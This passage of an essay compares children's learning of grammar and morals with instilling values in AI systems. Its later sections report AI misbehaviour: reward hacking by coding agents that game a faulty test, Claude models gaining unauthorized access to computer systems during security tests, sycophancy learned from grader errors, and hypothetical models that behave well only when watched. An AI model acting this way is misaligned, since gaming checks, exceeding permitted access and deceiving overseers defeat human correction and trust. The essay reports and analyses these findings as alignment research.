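Drift therefore isn't random, because children are more likely to change the parts of a language that they find hard to learn. A grammar that most children couldn't learn would not last a generation, so every language linguists can study has already been learned by many generations of children. Kirby contrasts this with Gold's model, in which the learner must be able to learn any language in the class. Real children learn languages that earlier children have already shaped.

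This weakens the argument from grammar. Suppose children could learn only one in a million of the grammars that take 700 bits to specify. Every surviving language would come from that small fraction, and children would succeed with nearly all of them, just as they do now. Their success rate is therefore almost no evidence of how well they would learn a complex target that nobody had adapted to them.

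Grammar is still a complex target despite the selection effect. Narrowing the possibilities by a factor of a million removes only about 20 bits, so a learner would still need 680 bits to pick out the right grammar and could not find it by chance. Step 4 of the argument still holds, since children do reach a target that is complex in this sense. But they reach it with help from earlier learners who had similar minds, and learners might not get the same help with a target that has a different history.

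## Whether human values are the same kind of target

The fifth premise of the argument from grammar is that human values resemble grammar in the relevant respects. John Rawls made a similar comparison in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), long before anyone applied it to AI. He compared describing people's sense of justice with describing native speakers' sense of grammaticality. A theory that matches speakers' judgments needs principles far more elaborate than any grammar they learned at school. Rawls thought a theory of justice might also need principles that go well beyond the maxims people quote.

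### Mikhail's moral grammar

The legal scholar John Mikhail turned Rawls's remark into a research program. He argues that people have an unconscious moral grammar, much of it innate. His best-known evidence comes from dilemmas about runaway trains. Nichols and Mallon (2006) report in *Moral dilemmas and moral rules* that most people think it is permissible to divert a train so that it kills one person instead of five, but not to push a stranger in front of a train to save five. One person dies and five live in both cases, so the outcome can't explain the difference.

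Mikhail explains it with the principle of double effect, under which harm done as a means to an end is worse than the same harm done as a side effect. Pushing the stranger works only if the train hits him, whereas diverting the train would work just as well if the other track were empty.

To apply this principle, people have to work out someone's goal, the means they intended to use and the side effects they expected. In Mikhail's account, the mind sorts an action into these parts before judging it, much as a listener groups words into phrases. Yet most people can't give a reason that fits all their answers to the dilemmas.

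This leads to a poverty-of-the-stimulus argument about morality. Children come to draw fine distinctions between kinds of harm that adults don't teach and mostly couldn't state, so some of the knowledge must be innate. Even opponents of this conclusion accept much of the description of what children hear. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, cite research showing that parents rarely explain moral rules to young children, and that when they do instruct them, they mostly say "no" or "don't".

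The evidence is better for some distinctions than for others. Jean Piaget thought that young children judged actions by their results, but later experiments with simpler stories found that children consider intentions from about age three. Most of the evidence about means and side effects comes from adults, who have had decades to learn the difference. To support the argument, researchers would have to show that children draw this distinction before they could have learned it, as Pullum and Scholz demanded for grammar.

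The distinction may not come from a moral faculty. Cushman (2014) notes that most psychological theories treat the principle of double effect as an accidental by-product of how the mind works. For example, it could result from the general way people decide what somebody intended or caused. Rex and Abrantes (2016), in *Moral Nativism*, find little evidence that moral judgments follow innate principles with a few adjustable settings, as Chomsky proposed for grammar. But they think the ease with which people learn some moral rules suggests that the brain is somehow prepared for them.

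### Learning how far a rule extends

The philosopher Shaun Nichols thinks children could learn such distinctions through ordinary statistical reasoning. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) relies on the *size principle*, which also helps explain how children learn words. When several hypotheses fit the examples, each new example favors the hypothesis that covers the fewest cases.

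*Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023) illustrates this with dice. A friend picks a die with between six and ten sides and rolls it 12 times, never getting a number above five. Any of the dice could have produced these rolls, but a given number comes up one time in six on the six-sided die and one time in ten on the ten-sided one. If those two dice were equally probable at the start, the 12 rolls make the six-sided die (10/6)^12, or about 460, times as probable as the ten-sided one.

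The same reasoning applies to moral rules. Suppose a child is deciding between a narrow rule against breaking toys and a wide rule that also forbids letting somebody else break them. Suppose also that half of all violations of the wide rule would be letting it happen. If adults point out ten violations and all ten are cases of breaking a toy, the odds of the narrow rule over the wide one rise by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024. The child can conclude that letting it happen is allowed, although nobody has said so. A learner could use the absence of bad questions to reject the any-auxiliary rule in the same way.

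Nichols explains the difference between means and side effects similarly. In May's example, someone might make a classmate cry to create a diversion, or might set off a fire alarm knowing that a classmate will cry. A rule against making people cry on purpose covers only the first case, while a rule against knowingly making them cry covers both. If adults object only to cases like the first, the child should prefer the narrower rule.

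These calculations assume that adults point out violations at random. If adults rarely comment on people who let things happen, their silence about it is weaker evidence. Suppose that under the wide rule only one complaint in ten would be about letting a toy get broken. Ten complaints in a row would then have a 35% chance of all being about breaking a toy, and hearing them would make the narrow rule only about three times as probable relative to the wide rule.

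### Hibbles and Glerks

Partington and colleagues tested the size principle on 480 adults and 120 children aged five to eight. Most participants saw an island with about 100 inhabitants from two groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About 35% of each group wore a particular item, such as a ribbon. The experimenters pointed out four wearers, all from one group, and said that each was breaking a rule. Participants then judged whether a member of the other group who wore the same item was also breaking the rule.

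If the four examples came from a group that made up 20% of the population, each is five times as probable under a narrow rule that applies only to that group as under a wide rule that applies to everyone. For a learner with no initial preference, the four together make the narrow rule 5^4, or 625, times as probable as the wide one. The table compares how often people applied the rule to the other group with the probability that this learner would give to the wide rule.

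| Size of the group breaking the rule | Learner with no preference | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the island | 0.2% | 28% | 52% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | – |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 55% |

The adults and the seven- and eight-year-olds changed their answers in the predicted direction. The five- and six-year-olds usually applied the rule to everyone, whatever the size of the group. All ages applied the rules more broadly than the model predicted. Learners need some bias toward broader rules, because otherwise they would always favor a rule that covers only the cases they have already seen.

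But a fixed bias toward wide rules doesn't explain the adults' answers well. If we read their percentages as probabilities, the answers in the first row require adults to have started out thinking the wide rule about 240 times as probable as the narrow one, while those in the last row require only about twice as probable. Adults seem to have given the four examples less weight than they have in the formula.

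People also learn from their experience with other rules. In Nichols and colleagues' experiments, a single example of someone deliberately causing an outcome was enough for people to conclude that the rule did not forbid allowing it. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest that people expect this because most of the rules they know work that way. People who had just learned three rules against allowing something were more likely to interpret a new rule in the same way, and three such rules had more effect than one. So experience can change the expectation, although this doesn't show that experience created it.

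### What the statistical account leaves out

Nativists object that the statistical account takes the difficult concepts for granted. A child can't count an example as intentional harm without already having some idea of intention and harm. Intentions are also hard to recognize when an action has several effects, as when someone diverts a train, saving five people and killing one. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) propose that people solve this with prior knowledge specific to such cases, which could be learned or innate.

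The rules in these experiments are also very simple. Ordinary morality includes exceptions for self-defense and duress, duties to rescue, and rules about taking unreasonable risks. To apply these, people have to compare what someone did with what that person could have done instead. An experiment about ribbons doesn't show that children could learn all this from examples.

May accepts more of Nichols's account but points out that many everyday wrongs are omissions or side effects, such as unpaid debts, unwashed dishes and forgotten birthdays. A full theory has to explain why people learn wide rules in these cases and narrow rules in others.

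### Which standard is correct

A child who speaks like the people around them has learned the language correctly. If everyone began to say "I donated the library a book", the sentence would become good English. Most people don't think morality works this way. A community that approves of slavery is wrong, and a child who learned its values perfectly would have learned the wrong thing. So anyone who claims that children reliably learn human values has to specify whether they mean the values of the child's community or better ones.

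People sometimes improve on the values they learned. May describes how Americans' attitudes toward gay people changed within a few decades, across age groups, ethnicities and religious denominations. He thinks a large part of the explanation is that people already loved and respected relatives and friends who later came out. They noticed that this was inconsistent with rejecting other gay people, and many resolved the inconsistency by accepting them too. A child who says "goed" is also being more consistent than adults are, but in grammar that counts as a mistake.

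Moral codes also vary more than grammar does within a society. People who grew up in the same town can disagree about the death penalty or eating meat, while native speakers of a language disagree mostly about rare sentences. Nearly every society restricts killing and stealing among its own members, but societies differ over whom the rules protect. Partington and colleagues give the example of the Mbuti, who thought it wrong to steal from one another but fine to steal from villagers.

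People may disagree even when they have seen the same evidence. Two randomly chosen adults who had seen members of the 20% group break the rule would have agreed about the other group only 60% of the time. These adults had seen only four examples, though, whereas children learn both language and morality over many years.

Even people who know the same rules may weigh them differently. Nichols and Mallon found that people distinguish whether an action breaks a moral rule from whether it is wrong, all things considered. Someone might think lying to a murderer breaks the rule against lying but is still right. To learn a community's values, a child has to learn which rule matters more in such cases.

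### How children find out that they are wrong

Parents correct children's behavior much more often than their grammar. At the hourly rates Hart and Risley observed, a child hears between 26,000 and 57,000 prohibitions a year. Many of these have nothing to do with morality, and a bare "no" doesn't show how far a rule extends. But parents can also state moral rules, such as "don't steal", whereas hardly any parent could state the rule for forming questions. *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (LaCroix, 2024) argues that people can pass on subtle values only because they have language.

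Stated rules still leave out most of the exceptions. May suggests that children learn about white lies partly by noticing that nobody gets punished for telling them, and partly by finding that being told one hardly hurts.

But children have a reason to hide bad behavior, which they don't have with bad grammar. A child says "falled" in front of everyone but may wait until the kitchen is empty before taking a cookie. Adults can object only to what they find out about, so every theft that gets a child into trouble fits both "don't steal" and "don't get caught stealing". A child who applied the size principle mechanically would prefer the second rule, because it covers fewer cases. A more sensible child would realize that adults' silence about undiscovered thefts isn't evidence either way. That child would then need an explanation from adults, or some bias of its own, to settle on "don't steal".

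### Values that earlier children have learned

Each generation has to learn its moral code from the one before, so surviving codes have probably become easier to learn, as languages have. According to May, Nichols thinks that rules against doing something, rather than against allowing it to happen, are common partly because they are easy to follow and enforce. The same selection effect therefore applies to children's success in learning existing moral codes as to their success in learning grammar.

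Selection for learnability is probably less strict for values than for grammar. People can repeat an ideal such as "love your enemies" for centuries even if few live up to it, but a grammar that nobody used would soon disappear. Human values also include preferences about situations that no one has faced yet, and earlier generations can't have made those easier to learn by passing them on.

### Knowing a rule and wanting to follow it

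People who know English grammar normally use it when they speak English, because they have little to gain by breaking its rules. But moral rules often forbid things that people want to do, so someone can know exactly what a moral code requires and not care. An anthropologist could learn the Mbuti rule about stealing well enough to predict what the Mbuti would say about any theft, without coming to agree that stealing from villagers is fine.

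In *Rational Rules* (2021), Nichols argues that learning a rule usually brings some motivation to follow it. He thinks people are automatically inclined to follow the rules they have in mind, including moral rules. The book's chapter *Is It Rational to Be Moral?* connects this to an old dispute. Internalists hold that judging something to be wrong necessarily gives a person some motivation to avoid it, while externalists think the motivation has to come from somewhere else, such as a desire to be good.

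Nichols's view is plausible for rules that people accept as their own, but the anthropologist doesn't accept the Mbuti rule. A child therefore has to accept a rule as well as learn it, and the resulting motivation has to be strong enough to compete with other desires. Feelings may help with this. *Norms with feeling* (Nichols, 2002) argued that distinguishing moral rules from conventions requires both knowing what is forbidden and responding to it emotionally. In his experiment, people treated disgusting behavior, such as spitting at the table, more like a moral violation than a breach of convention.

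The comparison with grammar works best for learning what a community's rules are, and much less well for coming to care about them. This is because learning a grammar requires nothing more than reliably producing good sentences, whereas a child can reliably give the right answers to moral questions and still behave badly.

Human learners may be innately motivated to follow rules. Partington and colleagues quote a proposal by Maciej Chudek and Joseph Henrich that natural selection favored people disposed to adopt their community's common behavior and even to "internalize" it as a motivation. If they are right, a learner without this disposition could get the same evidence as a child and learn the same rules, but have no wish to follow them.

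## What the argument implies for AI systems

Language models can now reliably tell grammatical English sentences from ungrammatical ones, so a machine can learn a grammar without a child's brain. Researchers disagree about whether training can instill good values as reliably. Optimists point out that people acquire complicated values from simple innate drives and experience. Pessimists reply that a machine can learn exactly what people value and still act on different goals.

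Developers build most language models in two stages. First, the model learns to predict a huge amount of text, and in doing so picks up grammar and a great deal about what people care about. Then, in post-training, people or other programs grade its behavior, and the training process makes highly graded behavior more likely. The disagreement is mostly about how post-training affects a model's goals.

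### Intricate values from simple drives

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argued in 2022 that alignment researchers were neglecting their best source of evidence, human beings. People are intelligent, and they reliably come to care about things in the world, such as their friends and their dogs. Some process in the brain must cause this, and researchers could study how it works. Most parents come to love their baby, though no gene could describe that particular baby in advance. Turner and Pope suspect that the genes supply a learning process and some fairly crude rewards, such as a signal that responds to sugar.

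If this is right, the innate part of human values could be quite small. One participant in the debate guesses that it consists of fewer than 100 signals, or 1,000 at most, each about as complicated as a fuzzy face detector. A description of the values that develop from these signals would be far longer, just as a description of Slovene is far longer than any instructions for it in a child's genes.

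The argument from grammar relies on learners ending up alike, but people differ a lot in how much they care about others. Pope finds these differences encouraging because choosing the kindest person out of 1,000 takes only about ten bits of selection, and that person may be much kinder than average. Developers who understood what makes people kind could perhaps go further. But this version of the argument drops the premise that learners succeed reliably. It shows that some people acquire very good values. Picking them out would require a test that unkind people couldn't fake.

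Critics also object that people mostly deal with others of roughly equal power. People treat animals, which can't retaliate, much worse than they treat one another, and a person who had always been able to crush any opponent might not turn out kind. Turner and Pope's supporters answer that parents have enormous power over small children and usually love them, and that some people come to care deeply about animals. Pope compares the situation to flight. No bird can lift a ton, but the principles that keep birds in the air also work for cargo planes.

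In 2023 Pope replied to Yudkowsky's frequent argument that evolution failed to make humans value genetic fitness. Natural selection favored people who passed on their genes, yet people now use contraception and eat ice cream. Pope answers that evolution could change only the genome, which corresponds to an AI's training code. It could not directly adjust what a brain had learned, whereas AI training directly adjusts what a model has learned. Early humans also had no concept of genetic fitness, so they could hardly have come to value it. A model trained on millions of pages about honesty does have a concept of honesty, and further training can build on it.

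Pope thinks people like ice cream simply because eating it triggers an innate reward. The lesson for developers would be to avoid rewarding an AI for bad behavior, which he admits is not easy. He also thinks a tendency is easier to instill when the training data contain many examples of it. Yudkowsky's test case for alignment is a machine that copies a strawberry cell by cell without destroying the world. By this reasoning, that goal would be harder to instill than keeping promises or looking after others, because human writing is full of people doing those things and almost nobody has ever tried to copy a strawberry.

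A model that has learned these concepts may need only a few more bits of information to pick out the right one. Pessimists can accept this, because many of them always expected a powerful AI to work out what people value and thought the hard part would be getting it to care.

### Why a wrong goal can survive training

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes this case in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. An AI that wrongly believes a bridge will hold has reason to change its mind when the bridge collapses, but nothing in the world contradicts an AI that wants the wrong thing. Training that makes an AI more capable will therefore tend to improve its beliefs, including those about human values, without necessarily improving its goals.

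Accurate beliefs can protect a bad goal from being corrected. Suppose an AI wants something its developers would hate, but understands what they reward and expects them to change its goals if it misbehaves. It will behave well while they are grading it. An AI with good goals would get the same grades, so training on those grades can't select for one over the other. The result then depends on the learner's bias, as it does with two grammars that predict the same sentences. Here, that bias is the training process's tendency to produce some kinds of goals rather than others.

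The participant who guessed at 100 signals explains the difference between competence and good values in a similar way. Almost any demanding long-term task rewards competence, whatever its purpose, but very few reward signals favor good values over everything that resembles them. On this view, good values are hard to instill for reasons that have little to do with complexity.

Learning grammar is more like forming beliefs than adopting values. A child with a wrong rule will keep expecting sentences that nobody says, and other people's speech can correct the mistake. Children's success therefore supports the prediction that an AI will learn what people value, a prediction both sides largely accept. It gives much less support to the prediction that the AI will adopt those values.

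An optimist could answer that the developers do the correcting. They can mark down bad behavior, and training then changes the model directly. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues agree that human judgment matters at every stage of alignment training, but list five weaknesses in it. People's judgments are biased and depend on context, their values conflict, and their attention is limited. They are poor at imagining what would have happened otherwise, and they can't check work beyond their expertise.

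Yudkowsky's list adds that graders make systematic errors. An AI that learns from them could ignore their occasional errors and still learn the systematic ones, much as Simon corrected his parents' scattered mistakes in signing but exaggerated their most common one.

*What Values May an AI Learn?*, part of an online introduction to alignment, describes such a case, in which a chatbot has a component that predicts how highly people will rate each possible answer. The component might learn to favor answers that match what the chatbot believes, which would make the chatbot honest, or answers that match what the *user* believes. The second rule is about as simple as the first and predicts ratings better, because people give low ratings to true statements they think are false.

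Suppose graders are mistaken about 2% of questions and rate answers by whether they agree with them. The rules "answer honestly" and "tell graders what they already believe" give the same answer to the other 98%. Out of 10,000 rated answers, 200 will count against the honest rule and none against the other. Collecting another 10,000 ratings would double the evidence against honesty. In the grammar puzzles, the examples fitted both the right rule and a wrong one, but here they favor the wrong one. Better-informed graders would help, and developers hope to get them by having other AI systems assist with the grading.

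Unlike the imaginary chatbot, which learns its goals from ratings alone, real language models start from human writing. *What Values May an AI Learn?* suggests that this is probably a large part of why they are mostly nice. It is unclear how much of that niceness would remain if developers relied increasingly on rewards.

### Drives that an AI lacks

People also learn from teachers who make mistakes and can't see everything, yet most people come to value honesty to some degree. *What Values May an AI Learn?* explains this with a theory associated with the researcher Steven Byrnes, which divides the brain into two parts. A learning subsystem does most of the thinking, and a steering subsystem supplies the innate rewards and can respond to what the learning subsystem is thinking about.

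One of these rewards concerns approval. People feel bad as soon as they imagine that somebody they like would disapprove, even if they are unlikely to be found out. This could explain how children learn "don't steal" instead of "don't get caught stealing". A child who takes a cookie while alone in the kitchen and pictures a parent's disappointment gets a small punishment even if nobody discovers the theft.

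| | Cookie theft that adults discover | Cookie theft that nobody discovers |
|---|---|---|
| Learner that responds only to adults' reactions | Punishment | Reward (the cookie) |
| Learner that also responds to imagined disapproval | Punishment | Reward, minus the discomfort |

The theory also explains psychopaths as people in whom this reward is extremely weak. They can learn the rules and follow them when doing so benefits them, but mostly don't seem to care about the rules for their own sake. If that is correct, ordinary experience is not enough to produce ordinary values, and a difference in the learner can matter a great deal, as it does in developmental language disorder.

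Byrnes's view is compatible with much of what Turner and Pope say. Byrnes accepts that a few innate drives plus experience can produce intricate values, but holds that the drives have to be the right ones and that nobody knows how to build an equivalent of the approval reward into an AI. Turner and Pope allow that people may have special biases without which they would develop entirely different values, and they see this possibility as one more reason to study how people learn.

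Human writing may be a partial substitute. It records what people do when they have these drives, including many cases where someone tells the truth to their own disadvantage when a lie would have gone unnoticed. A model that imitates such people will often act as if it had the drives too. Large models made up for lacking a child's grammatical bias by training on far more language than any child hears, and something similar could happen with values. But people also write about lying and cheating, and a model can imitate that too.

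### How human-like an AI has to be

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, discussed this question in a December 2025 talk, speaking only for himself. He was responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that training will give AI systems a tangle of strange drives that happen to earn high rewards, and that a superintelligent AI with such drives would want a world that is worthless to people and be able to bring it about.

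Carlsmith thinks the strange drives are plausible but far from certain. Models learn from human writing, researchers can recognize many human concepts inside them, and it has not been very hard to turn them into reasonable assistants. But models sometimes behave bizarrely. He describes one that was considering cheating on a task when its private reasoning turned into repeated phrases about "illusions" and "watchers". He also complains that some pessimists treat every failure as evidence for their view and ignore the successes.

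His main objection is that strange drives don't lead to disaster by themselves. Image-recognition programs are strange too. Someone can alter a picture of a gorilla so that a program labels it a school bus, yet these programs still classify most new pictures correctly. An AI with imperfect values will behave oddly in some situations, but pessimists need to show that it will behave catastrophically in the situations that matter.

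How good an AI's values must be depends on its job. An AI ruling the universe would need values that were almost exactly right, and Carlsmith wouldn't trust a human in that position either. He thinks developers should build assistants that follow instructions safely, refuse to take part in atrocities and don't resist being shut down. Yudkowsky argues that slightly wrong values could ruin the future, but Carlsmith knows of no comparable argument that a slightly strange assistant would try to seize power.

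Such an assistant would resemble Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner, which eventually produces only correct sentences without identifying the language. But that learner may make any finite number of mistakes first, and it cannot tell when it has made the last one. Eventual success is too weak a standard for a powerful AI if one of its mistakes could be irreversible.

Carlsmith recognizes this problem. At some point an AI will have its first real chance to take over, and developers can't rehearse that moment safely. He would at least like them to test a model thoroughly at a fixed level of ability before giving it new powers, so that its mind and its situation don't change at the same time.

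Carlsmith is also concerned about AI systems that search hard for the best possible plan. Two people who agree about everyday life may disagree badly about the strangest possible plans, and a thorough search will find those plans. He suggests that an AI should reject certain kinds of action instead of trying to maximize anything. Someone whose idea of honesty differs slightly from ours would refuse to say slightly different things than we would, but might still be safe. However, he acknowledges that an AI determined to achieve some distant result may find a harmful way to do it that its rules fail to exclude.

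### Knowing a norm and acting on it

Several 2026 papers treat models' moral knowledge separately from their behavior. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports earlier findings that larger models match people's moral and political values more closely. That earlier work also found that models' judgments about particular cases sometimes departed from the principles they endorsed, and that models adapted moral arguments to the user's apparent identity, which is close to the rule of telling people what they already believe.

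*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asks a model three questions about the same situation: whether reporting somebody would be right, whether people would do it, and whether the model itself would. This separates the model's judgment of what is right from its prediction of what people would do, which a model trained to predict human writing might easily confuse. The third answer is still only a statement, and the model may not act on it, just as a person who says "I would report it" may not.

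*Principled Under Pressure: Post-Training Decides Whether LLMs Act on Their Own Moral Judgment* (2026) tests conduct more directly by comparing a model's judgment with its recorded action. The model first judges what somebody else should do in a scenario. It then acts as an agent in a matching scenario, carrying out a task and choosing among definite options. There is a gap if it does what it has just called wrong. The paper attributes the size of this gap to post-training.

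The method compares a model's behavior with the model's own judgment, so researchers don't have to decide whose morality is correct. A model with terrible judgment could therefore pass by acting on it consistently. But if post-training does control the gap between a model's judgment and its behavior, then learning what is right isn't enough to make a model do it, as pessimists say, and developers have some power to narrow the gap, as optimists hope.

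A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), reports that the gap between knowing and doing "widens sharply" when models act as agents. In stress tests, some models that scored well on moral judgment behaved destructively when their goals conflicted or others put pressure on them. Researchers design stress tests to provoke bad behavior, so the results are weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary use. But they show that a good score on moral questions is a poor guide to how a model will act under pressure.

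### Agents that copy a cheat

In a large set of experiments, Vaid (2026), *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, shows how much a model's behavior can depend on its surroundings. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so that correct code would fail it. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or dishonestly by writing code designed to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

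Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Others worked in teams with a shared record of everyone's earlier code, which marked each piece as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The next table shows how three OpenAI models responded as the number of accepted cheats in the record increased.

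| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A developer who tested these models without the bad example might have preferred gpt-4.1 to gpt-5.6-terra, although the difference between 9% and 17% could be due to chance. When the context included one accepted cheat, gpt-4.1 behaved much worse. The hundred copies of BERT also differed in ways that a test could miss.

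The agents cheated even though the rule was in their instructions, so ignorance of it can't be the reason. They may not have cared much about the rule, or they may have taken the word "accepted" as a sign of what the people in charge really wanted, as a new employee might. A single sentence saying that code counts as accepted if it passes the visible tests was enough to make 30 of 68 agents cheat with no example to copy. In one experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

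Permission can't be the whole explanation. When an AI reviewer checked the code, it approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat then cheated too. Vaid suggests the agents also found in the record a method that worked, when every honest solution had failed.

Warnings from honest teammates helped, especially if they came before anyone had approved a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record contained an unlabeled cheat, compared with 82% if the cheat was marked as accepted. The habit also carried over to a new problem within the same conversation, where 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty record. It largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. The experiments did not change the models' weights, so the agents had not acquired lasting new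 values.

People also break rules more readily when they see others get away with it. Vaid's agents behaved rather like people, which counts against the idea that human-like motives would be enough to make an AI safe.

Claude Opus 5.5 was a clear exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. With 84 trials, its true rate of cheating could still be as high as 3.5%, and the trials were all programming tasks of one kind. Vaid also cites a study by Hu and others in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's. Still, the result shows that not every capable model copies a teammate's cheat.

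### What the present evidence supports

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models seemed "pretty well aligned". If he had to choose, he would probably prefer what Claude 3 Opus would want after full reflection to what a median human would want. This is a favorable judgment of the training methods, but he remained very worried about future models.

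The following summer, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, even though models like these can explain why hacking into strangers' computers is wrong. Their developers had deliberately left out the usual safeguards against hacking, and in three of the incidents a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) partly blames poor operational security. It also names two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

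Companies test models for bad values before releasing them. But *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on the tests. A model that had learned to recognize tests could behave well during them and badly the rest of the time.

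In October 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the claim was probably right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. But they judged Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

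The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked the review or removed parts of it but did neither. If the reviewers are right, the absence of a catastrophe so far is little evidence about the models' values, because a model with bad values might not have been able to cause one either. Developers are also working hard to remove the limits on ability that provide this safety.
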